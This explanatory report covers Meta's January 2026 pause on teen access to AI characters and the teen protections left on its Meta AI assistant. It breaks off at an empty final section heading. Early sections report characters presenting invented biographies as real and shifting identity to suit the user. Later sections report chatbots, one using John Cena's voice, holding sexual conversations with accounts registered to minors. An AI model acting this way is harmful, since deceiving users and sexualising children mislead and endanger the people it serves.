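# Meta's January 2026 pause on AI characters for teens: what it blocked and what it left running

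## Meta's two kinds of chatbot and the announcement of 23 January 2026

On 23 January 2026 Meta, the company behind Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, announced that teenagers worldwide would lose access to its AI characters, which are chatbots with their own names and personalities. Teenagers would keep Meta AI, the company's general-purpose assistant. Meta described the change as a pause that would last until a new version of the characters was ready.

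### The assistant and the characters

Meta introduced both kinds of chatbot in September 2023. *Introducing New AI Experiences Across Our Family of Apps and Devices* (2023), a post that accompanied the company's Connect conference, presented Meta AI as an assistant and 28 other "AIs" as characters. Both kinds generate their replies with large language models, software trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text.

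Meta AI is Meta's counterpart to ChatGPT, an assistant that answers questions, explains things, drafts text and draws pictures on request. At launch it could search the web through Microsoft's Bing and make images from a written description. Meta gave the example of a group of friends who ask it for hiking trails near Santa Cruz and later have it design a badge to commemorate the day. The assistant is available inside apps people already use. According to ConnectSafely's *Parent's guide to generative AI*, which Meta hosts on its website for families, a user can talk to it one-on-one or bring it into a group chat by typing "@MetaAI" and a question. It also has its own app and works through Meta's Ray-Ban glasses.

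An AI character also appears in a chat window, but it is presented as a particular individual, with a name, a picture, a manner of speaking and often an invented life story. The celebrity characters of 2023 had profiles on Instagram and Facebook, as people do. Billie was a "ride-or-die companion", Zach was a big brother who teased the user affectionately, and Perry was a professional golfer who helped with the user's stroke. Meta wrote that talking to them should feel like talking to familiar people. Most were worse than the assistant at looking things up, because all but Perry and a sports debater called Bru drew on information that largely predated 2023.

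Meta's help page for families, *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, includes a request for an easy after-school snack among its sample prompts. The assistant might suggest a quesadilla, list the ingredients, give four steps and offer a version without cheese. A character like Max, the "seasoned sous chef" whom the chef Roy Choi played in 2023, might suggest the same quesadilla, but also mention the cooks who used to eat it after a long shift, return to a joke from earlier in the chat and ask to hear how this one turns out. (Both replies are invented.) Unlike the assistant, the character has a personal history and invites the user to come back.

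A character's invented past can be elaborate. Ma (2025), in *Meta AI accounts turn on the company that created them*, described "Grandpa Brian", a Meta character presented in its replies as a retired African American entrepreneur born in Harlem in 1938 to Caribbean immigrants. When the CNN journalist Allison Morrow pressed for the source of this biography, the chatbot first described a real man named Brian blended with 99 other people, but later replied that the biography was entirely fictional. Another character, "Liz", was Black and queer in a chat with the Washington Post columnist Karen Attiah and Italian American in a chat with a white friend of Attiah's.

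Both chatbots also generated damning remarks about Meta's motives, which drew most of the attention at the time. The remarks are weak evidence about Meta, because a language model can invent a story about its own origins as easily as a childhood in Harlem. The company did not answer when Morrow asked whether Brian's story was credible. But the exchanges are useful examples of what a persona does in conversation. Users were meant to believe the backstory, at least during the chat, and Liz's changed depending on the user.

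The two products overlap in their uses. People also use the assistant one-on-one, and many characters do an assistant's work, such as teaching someone to cook. The difference between them is the persona and the kind of conversation it encourages.

### From celebrity personas to AI Studio

The first characters had the faces of celebrities. Kendall Jenner appeared as Billie, Tom Brady as Bru, and Snoop Dogg as "Dungeon Master", a character that led users through adventure stories. Meta gave the characters new names and occupations, so a user who messaged Bru was talking to a wisecracking sports debater who looked like Brady, not to a simulated Brady.

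The experiment lasted less than a year. TechRadar's *Meta’s celebrity AI avatars go from celeb status to no-shows* cited a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the characters had attracted few followers although Meta had paid some of the celebrities millions of dollars for their likenesses. In the summer of 2024, Meta took down the characters' Facebook and Instagram pages. Some of the chatbots kept working without the celebrities, and Bru's profile showed an AI-generated man in a football jersey instead.

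By then Meta had moved on to letting users create their own characters. On 29 July 2024 it began to open AI Studio, its tool for doing this, to people in the United States. In its launch post, Meta (2024) explained that anyone could start from a template or from scratch and choose the character's name, personality, tone, avatar and tagline. Users could keep a character private, share it with friends or let anyone find it on Instagram, Messenger, WhatsApp and the web. They could start building one on the AI Studio website, or by opening a new message on Instagram and tapping "AI chats".

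The category is broad. Early characters included one that gave advice on local dining customs, another that advised on camera lenses, and "Sammy The Stress Ball", which helped users through a stressful day at work. Creators, who publish to a following on Instagram, could also set up an AI version of themselves to answer fans' messages, with a label on each reply. In September 2024 Meta announced that fans would be able to hold something close to a video call with these versions.

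Meta kept running some characters of its own until January 2025, when journalists' conversations with Brian, Liz and others spread online. The company then deleted the accounts. Ma reported that a spokeswoman called them part of an early experiment and said Meta removed them because of a bug that kept people from blocking them.

Teenagers' access to user-made characters shrank well before the pause. In spring 2025, 404 Media's *Instagram Is Blocking Minors from Accessing Chatbot Platform AI Studio* reported that several Instagram accounts with under-18 birthdates got an error page each time they tried to open AI Studio, while adult accounts still worked. Days earlier, the Wall Street Journal had reported sexual conversations between some of Meta's chatbots and accounts registered to children. By October 2025, Meta said teens could still use a limited group of characters, on subjects such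 as education, sports and hobbies.

In an update of 10 August 2026, Meta announced that nobody, including adults, could create or edit characters in AI Studio any longer, though existing characters and chats would stay active.

Celebrities returned in a different role when Meta gave the assistant a voice in September 2024. CNN (2024) reported that users could choose among computer-generated voices and those of Judi Dench, John Cena, Kristen Bell, Awkwafina and Keegan-Michael Key. Meta (2024), in its summary of that year's Connect conference, presented these voices as a feature of the assistant, so someone who picks Dench's voice is still using Meta AI rather than chatting with a separate character. The distinction is least clear here, because a famous voice conveys some personality in either product.

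### Teen Accounts and supervision

A Teen Account is an account with protective settings that Meta switches on by default for users aged 13 to 17. Meta introduced Teen Accounts on Instagram on 17 September 2024 (Meta, 2024), began extending them to Facebook and Messenger in April 2025, and by June 2025 had brought them to every country where Instagram operates. The settings limit who can message or tag a teen, filter sensitive content, and mute notifications between 10 pm and 7 am. Teens under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen a setting.

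Supervision, which links a parent's account to a teen's, is optional, and a family has to turn it on. The parent can then approve or refuse changes to the settings, cap the time the teen spends in an app and see whom the teen has messaged in the past seven days, but not the messages themselves. Meta reported in *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) that the number of US teens in supervision had more than doubled since the previous year. It gave no total, so it is unclear whether supervised teens are common or rare.

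### The October plan and the January update

The pause did not get an announcement of its own. Meta added it as an update to a blog post that was then three months old. Mosseri and Wang (2025), in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, had set out the company's approach to teenagers and AI on 17 October 2025. Adam Mosseri is the head of Instagram and Alexandr Wang is Meta's chief AI officer. Parents using supervision could already see whether a teen was chatting with AI characters, and could limit total time in the app to as little as 15 minutes a day. The post promised them three new tools:

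- a switch to turn off a teen's one-on-one chats with AI characters entirely;
- a way to block particular characters and leave the rest available;
- a view of the topics that a teen discusses with characters and with the assistant.

Meta planned to release the tools early in 2026, starting on Instagram, in English, in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The plan already treated the two products differently. *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions* (Ortutay, 2025) noted that parents would not be able to turn off the assistant, and that they would see the topics of chats but not the full chats.

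Meta published the update at 9 am Pacific time on Friday 23 January 2026. It had started to build a new version of AI characters, it wrote, and was "temporarily pausing teens’ access to existing AI characters globally" in the meantime. Access would end "in the coming weeks" for everyone who had given Meta a teen's birthday, and for people who had given an adult's birthday but whom its age prediction software classified as teens. Teens would keep access to the assistant, with age-appropriate protections on by default. Oreskovic (2026), in *Meta abruptly halts teen access to its AI characters*, noted that Meta had disclosed the changes quietly, and reported that adults would keep the characters and that the company had given no date for the teen version.

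Meta released little about the new characters. *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* (Diallo, 2026) cites a report by the technology site TechCrunch that they would give age-appropriate answers and keep to topics like education, sport and hobbies. In October, Mosseri and Wang had given nearly the same description of the characters teens were already using. The clearest difference was that the new characters would have parental controls from the start.

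Under its October plan, Meta would have left the characters running and given parents a way to turn them off. Instead, it turned them off for every teen it could identify. It postponed the switch and the block until the new version arrived, because there was nothing left for parents to turn off or block. The pause also reached many more households, since it required nothing of parents, while the October tools would have worked only in families that had set up supervision and then chose to use them. However, parents who were content with a homework or sports character could not keep it for their teen.

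Meta kept the view of topics, but only for the assistant. In April 2026 it released the view to supervising parents in the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and Brazil, with other countries to follow within weeks. Parents see headings such as School or Health and Wellbeing for the past seven days, separately for each app, and can tap a heading to see the categories within it. They do not see the teen's questions or the assistant's replies. The first release covered Facebook, Messenger and Instagram, but not the separate Meta AI app. According to *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026), Meta began adding supervision to that app on 5 October 2026, almost a year after Mosseri and Wang published the plan.

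## What the pause blocked, for whom and for how long

By January 2026, Meta had already closed most of its AI characters to teenagers whose age it knew, and the pause closed the rest.

### What teens could still use in January 2026

In April 2025, 404 Media found that minors' accounts on Instagram could not open AI Studio, which was then both a tool for making characters and a place to discover them. 404 Media's tests did not establish whether minors could still reach the characters themselves, since a profile, a direct link or an old chat can keep working after a catalogue is removed.

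Teens could probably still reach some characters, because Meta was still cutting them off from characters four months later. According to *Meta updates chatbot rules to avoid inappropriate topics with teen users*, a news report from August 2025, the user-made characters on Instagram and Facebook included sexualized ones called "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl". Meta planned to keep teens away from characters that might hold inappropriate conversations. Otway, a company representative, said teens would be limited to "a select group of AI characters for now" as an extra precaution while Meta refined its systems.

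When the pause began, teens had access only to that select group of characters, which covered subjects such as education, sports and hobbies. In October 2025 Mosseri and Wang ruled out romance for these characters. They said Meta had designed them to avoid age-inappropriate discussions of self-harm, suicide and disordered eating with teens, and to direct teens to expert help where appropriate. They did not name the characters or disclose how many there were or how many teens used them, so nobody outside Meta can quantify what teens lost in 2026.

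As an invented example, a 15-year-old who had been practicing Spanish with a character that played a café owner in Madrid could still ask the assistant for vocabulary and corrections after the pause, but could no longer talk to the café owner. If the August 2025 limit worked as Meta described it, "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl" were already blocked on accounts that Meta knew to be teens', so the pause removed the tutors and sports fans that Meta itself had picked as suitable.

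### Features on each side of the line

Meta has not published a full list of what the pause covers, so this description relies on two short statements. In its January update, the company wrote that teens would lose access to AI characters "across our apps" but keep the assistant. On its help page for families, Meta adds that people under 18 can chat with Meta AI but not with AI characters, and that it has removed their entry points to AI Studio and their ability to start new chats with other AIs.

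The table applies those statements to each feature. "Not stated" marks the places where they leave the answer open.

| Feature | For teens during the pause | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's own characters | Covered | The January update applies to all existing characters, whoever made them |
| User-made characters | Covered | Meta's help page names AI Studio characters as off limits |
| Creators' AI versions of themselves | Covered, though Meta does not name them | The help page leaves under-18s only Meta AI to chat with |
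| Making a character | Covered | The help page rules out entry to AI Studio; since 10 August 2026 adults cannot make characters either |
| Old character chats | Not stated | The help page rules out new chats, with no word on reading old ones |
| Characters' profiles and posts | Not stated | Both statements concern access and chats in general terms |
| The assistant inside Meta's social and messaging apps | Left running | The January update keeps the assistant, without listing the apps |
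| The separate Meta AI app | Left running, though Meta does not name it | The January update keeps the assistant without excluding its app |
| Celebrity voices on the assistant | Not stated | Neither statement mentions voices |

The help page makes Meta AI the only exception for under-18s, so its wording covers the AI versions of themselves that creators set up in AI Studio, whether or not the persona is fictional. These versions are the least obvious of the covered features because they answer fans on behalf of a real person, such as a musician, and so might not seem to be characters.

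Whether the pause covered automatic replies is less clear, because Meta's two statements do not address them. Internet Matters, an online safety organization, notes in its guide to Meta AI that businesses and other accounts can use the assistant to answer messages. A teen who writes to a sneaker shop might get a reply that the assistant generated under the shop's name. Such a reply resembles one from a character because it appears under a name other than "Meta AI", but the shop is using it to handle customers, and few people would call that a persona.

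If teens can chat only with Meta AI, they presumably cannot send new messages to characters they had already been talking to. It is unclear whether they can still read their old chats. Meta was more explicit with adults in August 2026, when it stopped everyone from creating characters and promised that existing chats would stay active.

It is also unclear whether the pause covered profiles. *About AIs on Instagram*, a 2024 Meta page, lists starting a conversation with an AI separately from viewing and following characters' profiles and interacting with their content, so a ban on chatting would not necessarily stop a teen from scrolling through a character's posts. The January update uses the word "access", which is broad enough to include profiles, but the help page covers only chats and AI Studio. The distinction may matter little in practice, because Meta had deleted its own characters'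 profiles by early 2025.

The pause on characters may not cover Meta's celebrity voices, because the company treats them as a feature of the assistant. In the Wall Street Journal's April 2025 tests, which 404 Media summarized, a chatbot used John Cena's voice to act out a graphic sexual scenario with a user who identified as a 14-year-old girl. Meta sharply restricted explicit audio in licensed celebrity voices while the newspaper was working on the story. A teen might have lost a character who taught chess but kept Cena's voice, though Meta has not confirmed that teens can select the voices.

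Teens could clearly still use the assistant itself, since *Meta AI will bring parents into the loop when teens mention self-harm* (Mangalam, 2026) reported in July that Meta was adding parental alerts to teens' conversations with it. Internet Matters gives the assistant's minimum age as 13.

The pause is also wider than the parental switch Meta promised in October. That switch would have turned off only one-on-one chats with characters. The January wording has no such limit, so the pause would cover characters in group conversations too.

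### How Meta decides who is a teen

The pause applies to people under 18, but Meta does not know everyone's age. It set out a test with two stages.

1. Meta looks at the birthday that the user has given. If it makes the user a teen, the account loses the characters.
2. If the birthday makes the user an adult, Meta's age prediction software looks for signs that it is false. If Meta suspects a teen, the account loses the characters as well.

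Everyone else keeps access to the AI characters. The second stage can remove access but not restore it, so a 30-year-old who once typed the wrong year and appears in Meta's records as 16 is blocked at the first stage, even if the account looks like an adult's.

Meta has disclosed some of the signals it uses to predict age. In 2021 its examples were birthday greetings that mention an age, such as "Happy 21st Bday!", and the age a person has given on a linked account in another Meta app. It has also said that it uses the accounts and posts a person interacts with, because people of the same age tend to behave alike. If a 15-year-old signed up with a birth year of 1999, but friends post "happy 15th" under a photo and most of the accounts the teen follows belong to pupils at one school, the software has good evidence that the birth year is wrong. It has much less evidence about a teen who posts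 nothing and follows only football clubs.

A calculation with assumed numbers, chosen for easy arithmetic, shows how the two stages combine. Before any restriction, 1,000 teen accounts and 9,000 adult accounts can use AI characters. All the adults gave their real birthday, as did 800 of the teens, while the other 200 teens gave an adult one. The software correctly identifies 70% of those 200 as teens and wrongly flags 1% of the adults.

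- The first stage blocks 800 teens.
- The second stage blocks another 140 teens, which is 70% of 200.
- The remaining 60 teens keep the characters.
- The software also flags 90 adults, who lose the characters by mistake.

In this example, Meta blocks 94% of teens and 1% of adults. Of the 230 accounts the software has flagged, 90 (39%) belong to adults, because there are so many adults that even a small error rate produces many mistakes.

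The number of teens who slip through is the number of teens, times the share who give an adult birthday, times the share of those the software misses. With the figures above, that is 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 60. If half of all teens gave an adult birthday, the same software would miss 150. Either better software or a more reliable first stage would lower the number.

Meta can also choose how confident the software must be before it treats someone as a teen. Suppose Meta sets a lower threshold, so that the software catches 90% of the 200 teens but wrongly flags 3% of the adults. Only 20 teens would then keep access, while 270 adults would lose it. Which threshold is better depends on how one weighs a teen's unrestricted access against an adult's inconvenience. For the pause alone, that inconvenience seems small, since a wrongly flagged adult loses only some chatbots. But Meta uses the same kind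 of prediction to put people into Teen Accounts, where a mistake also affects messages and notifications.

The 60 teens in the example also matter because the age test is older than the pause. In October 2025, Mosseri and Wang were already describing software that placed suspected teens under the existing protections. A teen who evaded it then had the adult selection of characters, rather than only those for education, sports and hobbies, and still had it after January 2026. The pause therefore changed nothing for the teens with the widest access. It mostly affected those who had been honest about their age or whom Meta had caught.

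The real size of the group is unknown. Meta gave no error rate for its age prediction in the January update or when it announced improvements in August. Outsiders cannot estimate how many teens the company misses, though Meta presumably can, for instance by checking its predictions against accounts whose age it has verified.

Adults whom the software mistakes for teenagers have some recourse. When Meta extended age prediction in the United States in April 2025, it told users they could change their settings if the software had misjudged them. Instagram's usual methods for proving age, introduced in 2022, are uploading an identity document or recording a video selfie, from which the British company Yoti estimates the person's age. In Yoti's published tests, its estimates for teenagers were off by a little over a year on average. That is accurate enough to tell a 13-year-old from an adult but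 not a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old, so a document is safer proof for an 18-year-old. Meta did not mention an appeal in the January update, but an adult who proves their age would presumably get the characters back along with the other adult settings.

The first stage may become more reliable if app stores have to pass verified ages to developers, as Meta (2026) argued they should in *Meta's Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General*. The 200 teens in the example would then mostly fail at that stage, and much less would depend on the prediction. In the same announcement, on 26 August, Meta said it was strengthening the technology that identifies 13- to 17-year-olds who give an adult birthday. That promise is part of a settlement with 52 attorneys general of US states and territories, which still needed a judge's approval at the time.

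A teen with a correctly labelled account can also get around the test by opening a second account with an adult birthday and looking for the characters there. In the settlement, Meta agreed to notify supervising parents when a teen links a secondary account, but a teen trying to avoid the restrictions has little reason to link the two.

### When the block began and whether it still stands

Meta promised to end teens' access to AI characters within weeks but did not name a day, so a teen could probably still chat with a character on the evening of the announcement. The American Bazaar reported in April that Meta had paused access in January, but January is a better date for the decision than for when teens lost access. By the middle of 2026, Meta's help page described the block as in force. The pause therefore took effect between late January and mid-2026, most likely early in that period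 if Meta kept to its schedule.

Meta announced the pause as worldwide from the start, although it tends to introduce its measures on teens and AI in a few countries first. The parental tools in its October plan were to start in four English-speaking countries, and the August 2026 settlement covers only the participating US states and territories. The effect of the pause still varied by country because Meta had not offered every feature everywhere. An undated Internet Matters guide described AI Studio as available in the United States, with a British release still to come. The pause removed fewer characters for teens in countries without AI Studio.

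Meta said teens will get AI characters back when "the updated experience is ready". Meta alone decides when that is, and it set no deadline or minimum standard for the new version. It also did not commit to consulting a regulator or publishing test results before letting teens back in.

Early reports differed on what that version would be. According to the TechCrunch report that Diallo summarized, Meta wanted to develop a special version of its characters for teens. The American Bazaar similarly described a redesign better suited to younger users. But Meta spokesperson Sophie Vogel told The Verge, in a story republished by Ammon News as *Meta is stopping teens from chatting with its AI characters*, that the new version would be for both adults and teens. She explained that Meta did not want to build the parental controls twice, first for the old characters and then for their replacements.

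Vogel's account is the more direct evidence, and it agrees with the January update, in which Meta promised a better experience for "people" in general. The reports are compatible if Meta is rebuilding the characters for everyone and will add parental controls and a narrower set of topics for teens. In that case, a delay to the adult product could prolong the pause for teens even if the teen safeguards were finished.

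Meta has since told the public little about its progress. On 16 April 2026 it again updated the post where it had announced the pause, but only to clarify that the Motion Picture Association, which is behind American movie ratings, had not endorsed its content settings. The August announcement of the settlement lists time limits, night-time blocks, filters and age checks but does not mention AI characters. Meta also ended character creation that month, which could be a step toward replacing the old characters or a sign that it is losing interest in them.

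As of early December 2026, Meta does not appear to have released the new version to teens or given a date for it. The pause has lasted more than ten months. Anyone who was already 17 when Meta announced it will be 18 by 23 January 2027, and may then regain access to the characters as an adult even if the pause continues.

### Waddle World

One product from the autumn of 2026 could be mistaken for the promised return of AI characters for teens. In late October Meta released Waddle World, a phone app in which the user hatches and looks after a virtual pet, much like the 1990s keychain toy Tamagotchi. Hutchinson (2026) presented it as an app for children in *Meta launches two new AI apps, including one aimed at kids*. If that were right, Meta would have launched an AI companion of sorts for minors while keeping its AI characters from them.

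Two other reports contradict this. Loupia (2026), in *Meta lance un drôle de Tamagotchi dopé à l'IA qui vous écoute*, reported that Meta offers the app free to adults in the Philippines, on iPhones and Android phones. Langerman (2026), in the Hebrew article *מטא השיקה את Waddle World*, also described it as for adults only. Hutchinson agreed about the Philippines, and may have inferred the young audience from the app's childlike look, a cartoon pet in the style of a 16-bit video game. Because a restriction to adults is a more specific claim than a description of the intended audience, Waddle World is very unlikely to be the version that teens are waiting for.

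Whether Waddle World offers conversation with a character depends on how much back-and-forth counts as conversation. Users tell the pet about their day, and it rewrites the account as an illustrated diary page. The pet can remember what users have told it, and Meta's app store description, which Hutchinson quoted, invites them to let it "get to know you". *Meta's Waddle World is a Tamagotchi-like AI pet app* (Moon, 2026) quotes the company's summary of the app as a "daily journal disguised as a pet".

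Like an AI character, the pet listens, remembers and writes something back. It is unclear from these descriptions whether it also replies to each message, as the café owner in Madrid would in a chat. Someone who tells it about a quarrel with a friend gets a diary page about the quarrel, but may not be able to ask the pet for its opinion.

The design also leaves out some common ways of bringing users back. Meta advertises that the app has no streaks or scores, and Langerman noted that it lacks addictive mechanisms. Users may still return the next day because the pet remembers their lives. If Meta opened the app to teenagers, it would have to decide whether the pet counts as an AI character, which it has not made clear in its statements on the pause.

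## What stayed on: the Meta AI assistant and its protections for teens

When Meta paused access to its AI characters for teenagers, it promised that teens could keep using its AI assistant "with default, age-appropriate protections in place". Two of the measures Meta describes apply without a family asking for them: a content standard for the assistant's answers, and a referral to help when a teen raises suicide or self-harm. The other measures start only after a parent and a teen have set up supervision.

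| Measure | Who gets it | Trigger | What the teen sees | What the parent sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13+ content setting | Every Teen Account | A prompt that calls for something unsuitable | A refusal or a safer topic | Nothing without supervision |
| Crisis referral | Every Teen Account | Signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Helplines and encouragement to talk to an adult | Nothing without supervision |
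| App time limit | Supervised teens, if the parent sets one | The day's total in the app | A reminder or a block | Time spent in the app |
| Topic insights | Supervised teens | Any prompt with enough content to classify | The same topics as the parent | Up to ten topics from the past seven days |
| Self-harm alert | Teens supervised on Instagram, in four countries at first | A chat that suggests the teen is at risk | Not stated | An alert with expert advice |
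| Limited Content setting | Supervised teens, if the parent chooses it | A wider range of prompts than under 13+ | More refusals, and a notice of the change | A request if the teen wants to change it back |

### The 13+ content setting

The 13+ content setting applies to the posts and videos teens see and, since October 2025, to the answers the assistant gives them. Mosseri and Wang said the goal was to avoid answers that would feel out of place in a movie suitable for 13-year-olds.

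That is a loose standard, and Meta has published only a few examples of what it rules out. In a July post, *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026), Meta wrote that it trains the assistant not to have sexual or romantic conversations with teens or give them recipes for alcoholic drinks. The assistant should steer them to a safer topic instead. If a 14-year-old asks for a margarita recipe, for example, it might refuse and offer a lime soda recipe. On its help page for families, Meta adds that the guidelines for teens are also stricter on risky stunts and profanity.

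If a teen studying for a biology test asks how the liver breaks down alcohol, the answer would be suitable for a 13+ movie, so the assistant should presumably give it. A question about how many drinks make someone pass out is harder, because the teen might be asking before a dare or because a friend will not wake up. Meta has not published rules for such questions.

Meta also introduced the setting in stages, starting with AI in English in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. In its June announcement, *Strengthening Teen Accounts With New Safety Updates on Instagram and Facebook* (2026), Meta said it was bringing 13+ content settings to Teen Accounts worldwide on Instagram, Facebook and Messenger. But Meta still planned to introduce the movie-based standard for the assistant in Japan "soon", according to CoRRiENTE's *Meta AIの10代向け保護者機能、日本でも開始。質問トピックやコンテンツを管理可能に* (2026), a Japanese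 news report of 6 October. The same report describes 13+ as the default that Japanese parents can tighten, so it is unclear how much of the standard was already in effect there. If the report is right about the delay, some teens still had the assistant for months after the pause without the full protection.

It is also unclear whether the setting applies on WhatsApp. The assistant is available there, but Meta's June announcement covered Teen Accounts on its three other big apps. On any app, the setting protects only users whom Meta knows or suspects to be teens.

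### Why Meta says "inspired by" movie ratings

Meta used to compare its standard to movie ratings more directly. eWeek's *Meta Rolls Out New AI Parental Controls Amid Rising Concerns*, an article on the October 2025 plan, reported that Teen Accounts already restricted content to "PG-13 standards". The Motion Picture Association's PG-13 rating warns parents that some of a film may be unsuitable for children under 13. Mosseri and Wang's post no longer uses the label and now describes answers "inspired by movie ratings for ages 13+ and parent feedback".

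After reaching an agreement with the association, Meta changed the wording, first in the October post and then in its 7 May 2026 post about topic insights. The 12 April version of *Setting the scene* (Rodgers, 2025), a guide for parents on Meta's website, also refers to "13+ content ratings".

Besides denying any endorsement, Meta says in its notes on the agreement that it did not work with the association on the settings and that the association does not rate content on Instagram. Meta says it drew on the association's public guidelines and on feedback from parents. The notes do not include the terms of the agreement, but they suggest that the association objected to how parents could interpret the PG-13 comparison. A film gets a PG-13 rating after a board watches and judges it, so a parent who read that the assistant followed PG-13 standards could easily have assumed that the board had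 judged the assistant too.

The new wording is also more accurate about how a chatbot works. The assistant writes a new answer to every prompt, so nobody can review all its answers in advance the way a board can watch a finished film before its release. Meta can only train the model toward a standard and check samples of its answers.

The assistant's rules are stricter than the film ratings on romance and alcohol. Many films for 13-year-olds include a love story or a character who orders a martini, but the assistant is supposed to refuse to engage in romance with teens or give them cocktail recipes. The stricter rule on romance makes sense because a teen only watches the romance in a film but would take part in one with a chatbot.

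### Suicide, self-harm and eating disorders

Claims Journal (2025) reported in September that Meta was now blocking its chatbots from discussing suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and inappropriate romance with teens, and was directing teens to expert resources instead.

Meta has since described the rule in stricter and gentler terms. On its help page, Meta says the assistant "will not engage" with teens on suicide or eating disorders and will point to help when appropriate. In the July post, Meta describes a gentler approach: when a teen seems to be thinking about suicide or self-harm, the assistant gives crisis helplines and encourages the teen to reach out to a parent or another trusted adult, such as a counselor.

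How strictly Meta applies the rule matters to a teen in distress. If a 16-year-old writes that everything has felt pointless lately, and the assistant gives a phone number and ends the conversation, the teen gets no bad advice but may feel dismissed. Meta asked more than 75 clinicians who specialize in teen mental health to review the assistant's responses to hundreds of prompts. Meta said it was using their feedback to make the assistant acknowledge a teen's feelings and avoid ending the conversation too abruptly.

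Meta seems to be moving from refusals toward short, sympathetic replies that direct the teen to a person. That is probably an improvement, though the model can make more mistakes in a longer reply. Meta did not publish how many responses the clinicians found unsuitable, so its account of the review does not show how well the assistant performs.

### Time limits

Parents can set a time limit only for the whole app, not for the assistant alone. Time spent talking to AI counts toward that limit. Parents can choose whether Instagram reminds the teen when the limit is reached or blocks further use, according to Meta's help page on supervision.

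Homework help and scrolling both count toward this kind of limit. If a teen with a 15-minute limit on Instagram spends 12 minutes on algebra with the assistant, only three minutes are left for friends' posts. The teen can then continue the algebra in the separate Meta AI app, because Meta lists no time limit among that app's supervision controls.

A daily time limit is also becoming the default for teens in parts of the United States. Under Meta's August 2026 settlement with the attorneys general, teens get two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook combined and need a parent's permission to remove the limit. Both apps also block most features between midnight and 6 am. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* reported that the court entered the judgment on 26 August and that Meta's deadlines for carrying it out run from the following day.

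It is unclear how far these new limits restrict the assistant. ABC News' *Meta settlement sparks social media changes for teens* (2026) reported that direct messages do not count toward the two-hour limit and stay available overnight. A teen can chat with the assistant one-on-one, much as with a friend. If Meta treats such a chat as a direct message, a teen could talk to the assistant at 2 am while the rest of Instagram is closed.

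### April 2026: what a supervising parent can read

Meta's first addition of 2026 was the view of topics, which it calls insights. One sample prompt on Meta's help page is about a friend whose siblings often ignore him. A 15-year-old with a supervised account might ask the assistant on Instagram how to cheer this friend up.

1. The question is suitable under the 13+ setting, so the assistant answers it, perhaps by suggesting that the two boys spend an afternoon together.
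2. Meta classifies the prompt. Its help page lists 16 topics, and this prompt falls under Relationships.
3. The parent opens Family Center, the area of Meta's apps and website for supervision, and finds "Topic insights" on the teen's dashboard.
4. The parent reads "Relationships", followed by subtopics such as couples, families, friendships, relationship struggles and self-identity.

Meta shows all of the subtopics whenever a prompt concerns any one of them, so the parent in this example learns only that the teen asked about a relationship of some kind. A parent who notices "couples" and "relationship struggles" might reasonably suspect a breakup, even though the teen was being kind to a friend.

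Meta also shows parents the topic when the assistant has refused to answer. Android Central's *Meta gives parents a way to see what their teens are asking* presented this as a way to keep them informed when a teen brings up self-harm or an eating disorder. It is a weak safeguard, because neither subject has its own topic. A question about either would presumably appear under Health and Well-being, as would one about a sprained ankle. The request for a margarita would probably appear under Lifestyle, where Meta also puts its example of an after-school snack.

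Meta shows at most ten topics at a time from a teen's conversations with the assistant, and it does not explain how it chooses them if there are more. It also leaves out prompts too short or vague to classify, such as a greeting.

The lack of detail protects teens' privacy, and teens can see the same topics as their parents. To help families discuss the topics, the Cyberbullying Research Center worked with Meta on eleven questions for parents to ask. One is whether the teen has ever asked AI something because it felt easier than asking a real person. The advice that comes with the questions suggests that parents look at the topics with their teen, which is sensible because the headings reveal little.

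Android Central reported that the advocacy group Fairplay objected to the feature because it makes parents, rather than the platform, responsible for safety. The objection is fair for insights, which don't change the assistant's answers. It applies less to the 13+ setting, which works without effort from parents.

Along with the insights, Meta introduced an AI Wellbeing Expert Council to advise it on AI for teens. The council combines members of Meta's existing advisory groups on suicide and self-harm, youth, and body image with new members who specialize in responsible and ethical AI. The new members include people from the National Council for Suicide Prevention and the University of Michigan. The council meets Meta's teams regularly and commented on the insights before their release. Meta says the council gives input and feedback, but has not said that the council can stop a product or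 will publish its advice.

### July 2026: alerts about suicide and self-harm

In July, Meta introduced alerts that give parents much more information than a topic heading. An AI system scans teens' chats with the assistant for signs of suicide risk or self-harm, including subtle references. A human reviewer checks every flagged chat before Meta alerts the parent. If the teen's intent is ambiguous, Meta still sends the alert, accepting that some will be false alarms.

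In the earlier example, the 15-year-old might write a few days later that he has been thinking about hurting himself. The assistant should direct him to a helpline and encourage him to talk to an adult. If the system flags the chat and the reviewer agrees, his parent gets an alert with expert advice on how to talk to him about it. Meta has not said that the alert quotes the chat, so the reviewer may read exactly what he wrote while his parent learns only that there is cause for concern.

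ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents* (2026) reported that the alerts began on 16 July for parents who use Instagram's supervision tools in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Meta planned to offer them worldwide by the end of the year. In October, CoRRiENTE still described the alerts to Japanese readers as being in development.

Instagram already had a similar alert for searches. Ortutay reported in *Instagram says it will notify parents* that the app would notify supervising parents if a teen repeatedly searched for terms clearly associated with suicide or self-harm. The chat alert can be triggered by a single conversation, which makes sense because a sentence to a chatbot usually reveals more about a person's state of mind than a search term does.

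Human review should reduce false alarms, but it cannot catch chats the software misses, because no reviewer sees them. Meta has not published how often either mistake happens. The alerts also do not cover eating disorders. A teen who asks the assistant how to hide skipped meals should get a refusal and perhaps a referral, but the parent would see at most a general health topic.

Larry Magid, who heads ConnectSafely, supported the alerts in Meta's announcement. He believes that teens have a right to privacy, but that parents need to know if their child may be in danger. On balance that seems right, because a parent who knows can act quickly. But some teens confide in a chatbot because they do not want their parents to know, and a few have parents who are part of the problem. A teen who expects an alert may stop telling the chatbot about the problem, and would then not see the helpline number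 either.

Meta is also building a way to contact emergency services when a chat suggests that someone may be about to take their own life. The feature would cover adults as well as teens, so it would not depend on supervision. The company already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram and made more than 19,000 such referrals in 2025.

### October 2026: the Meta AI app and the Limited Content setting

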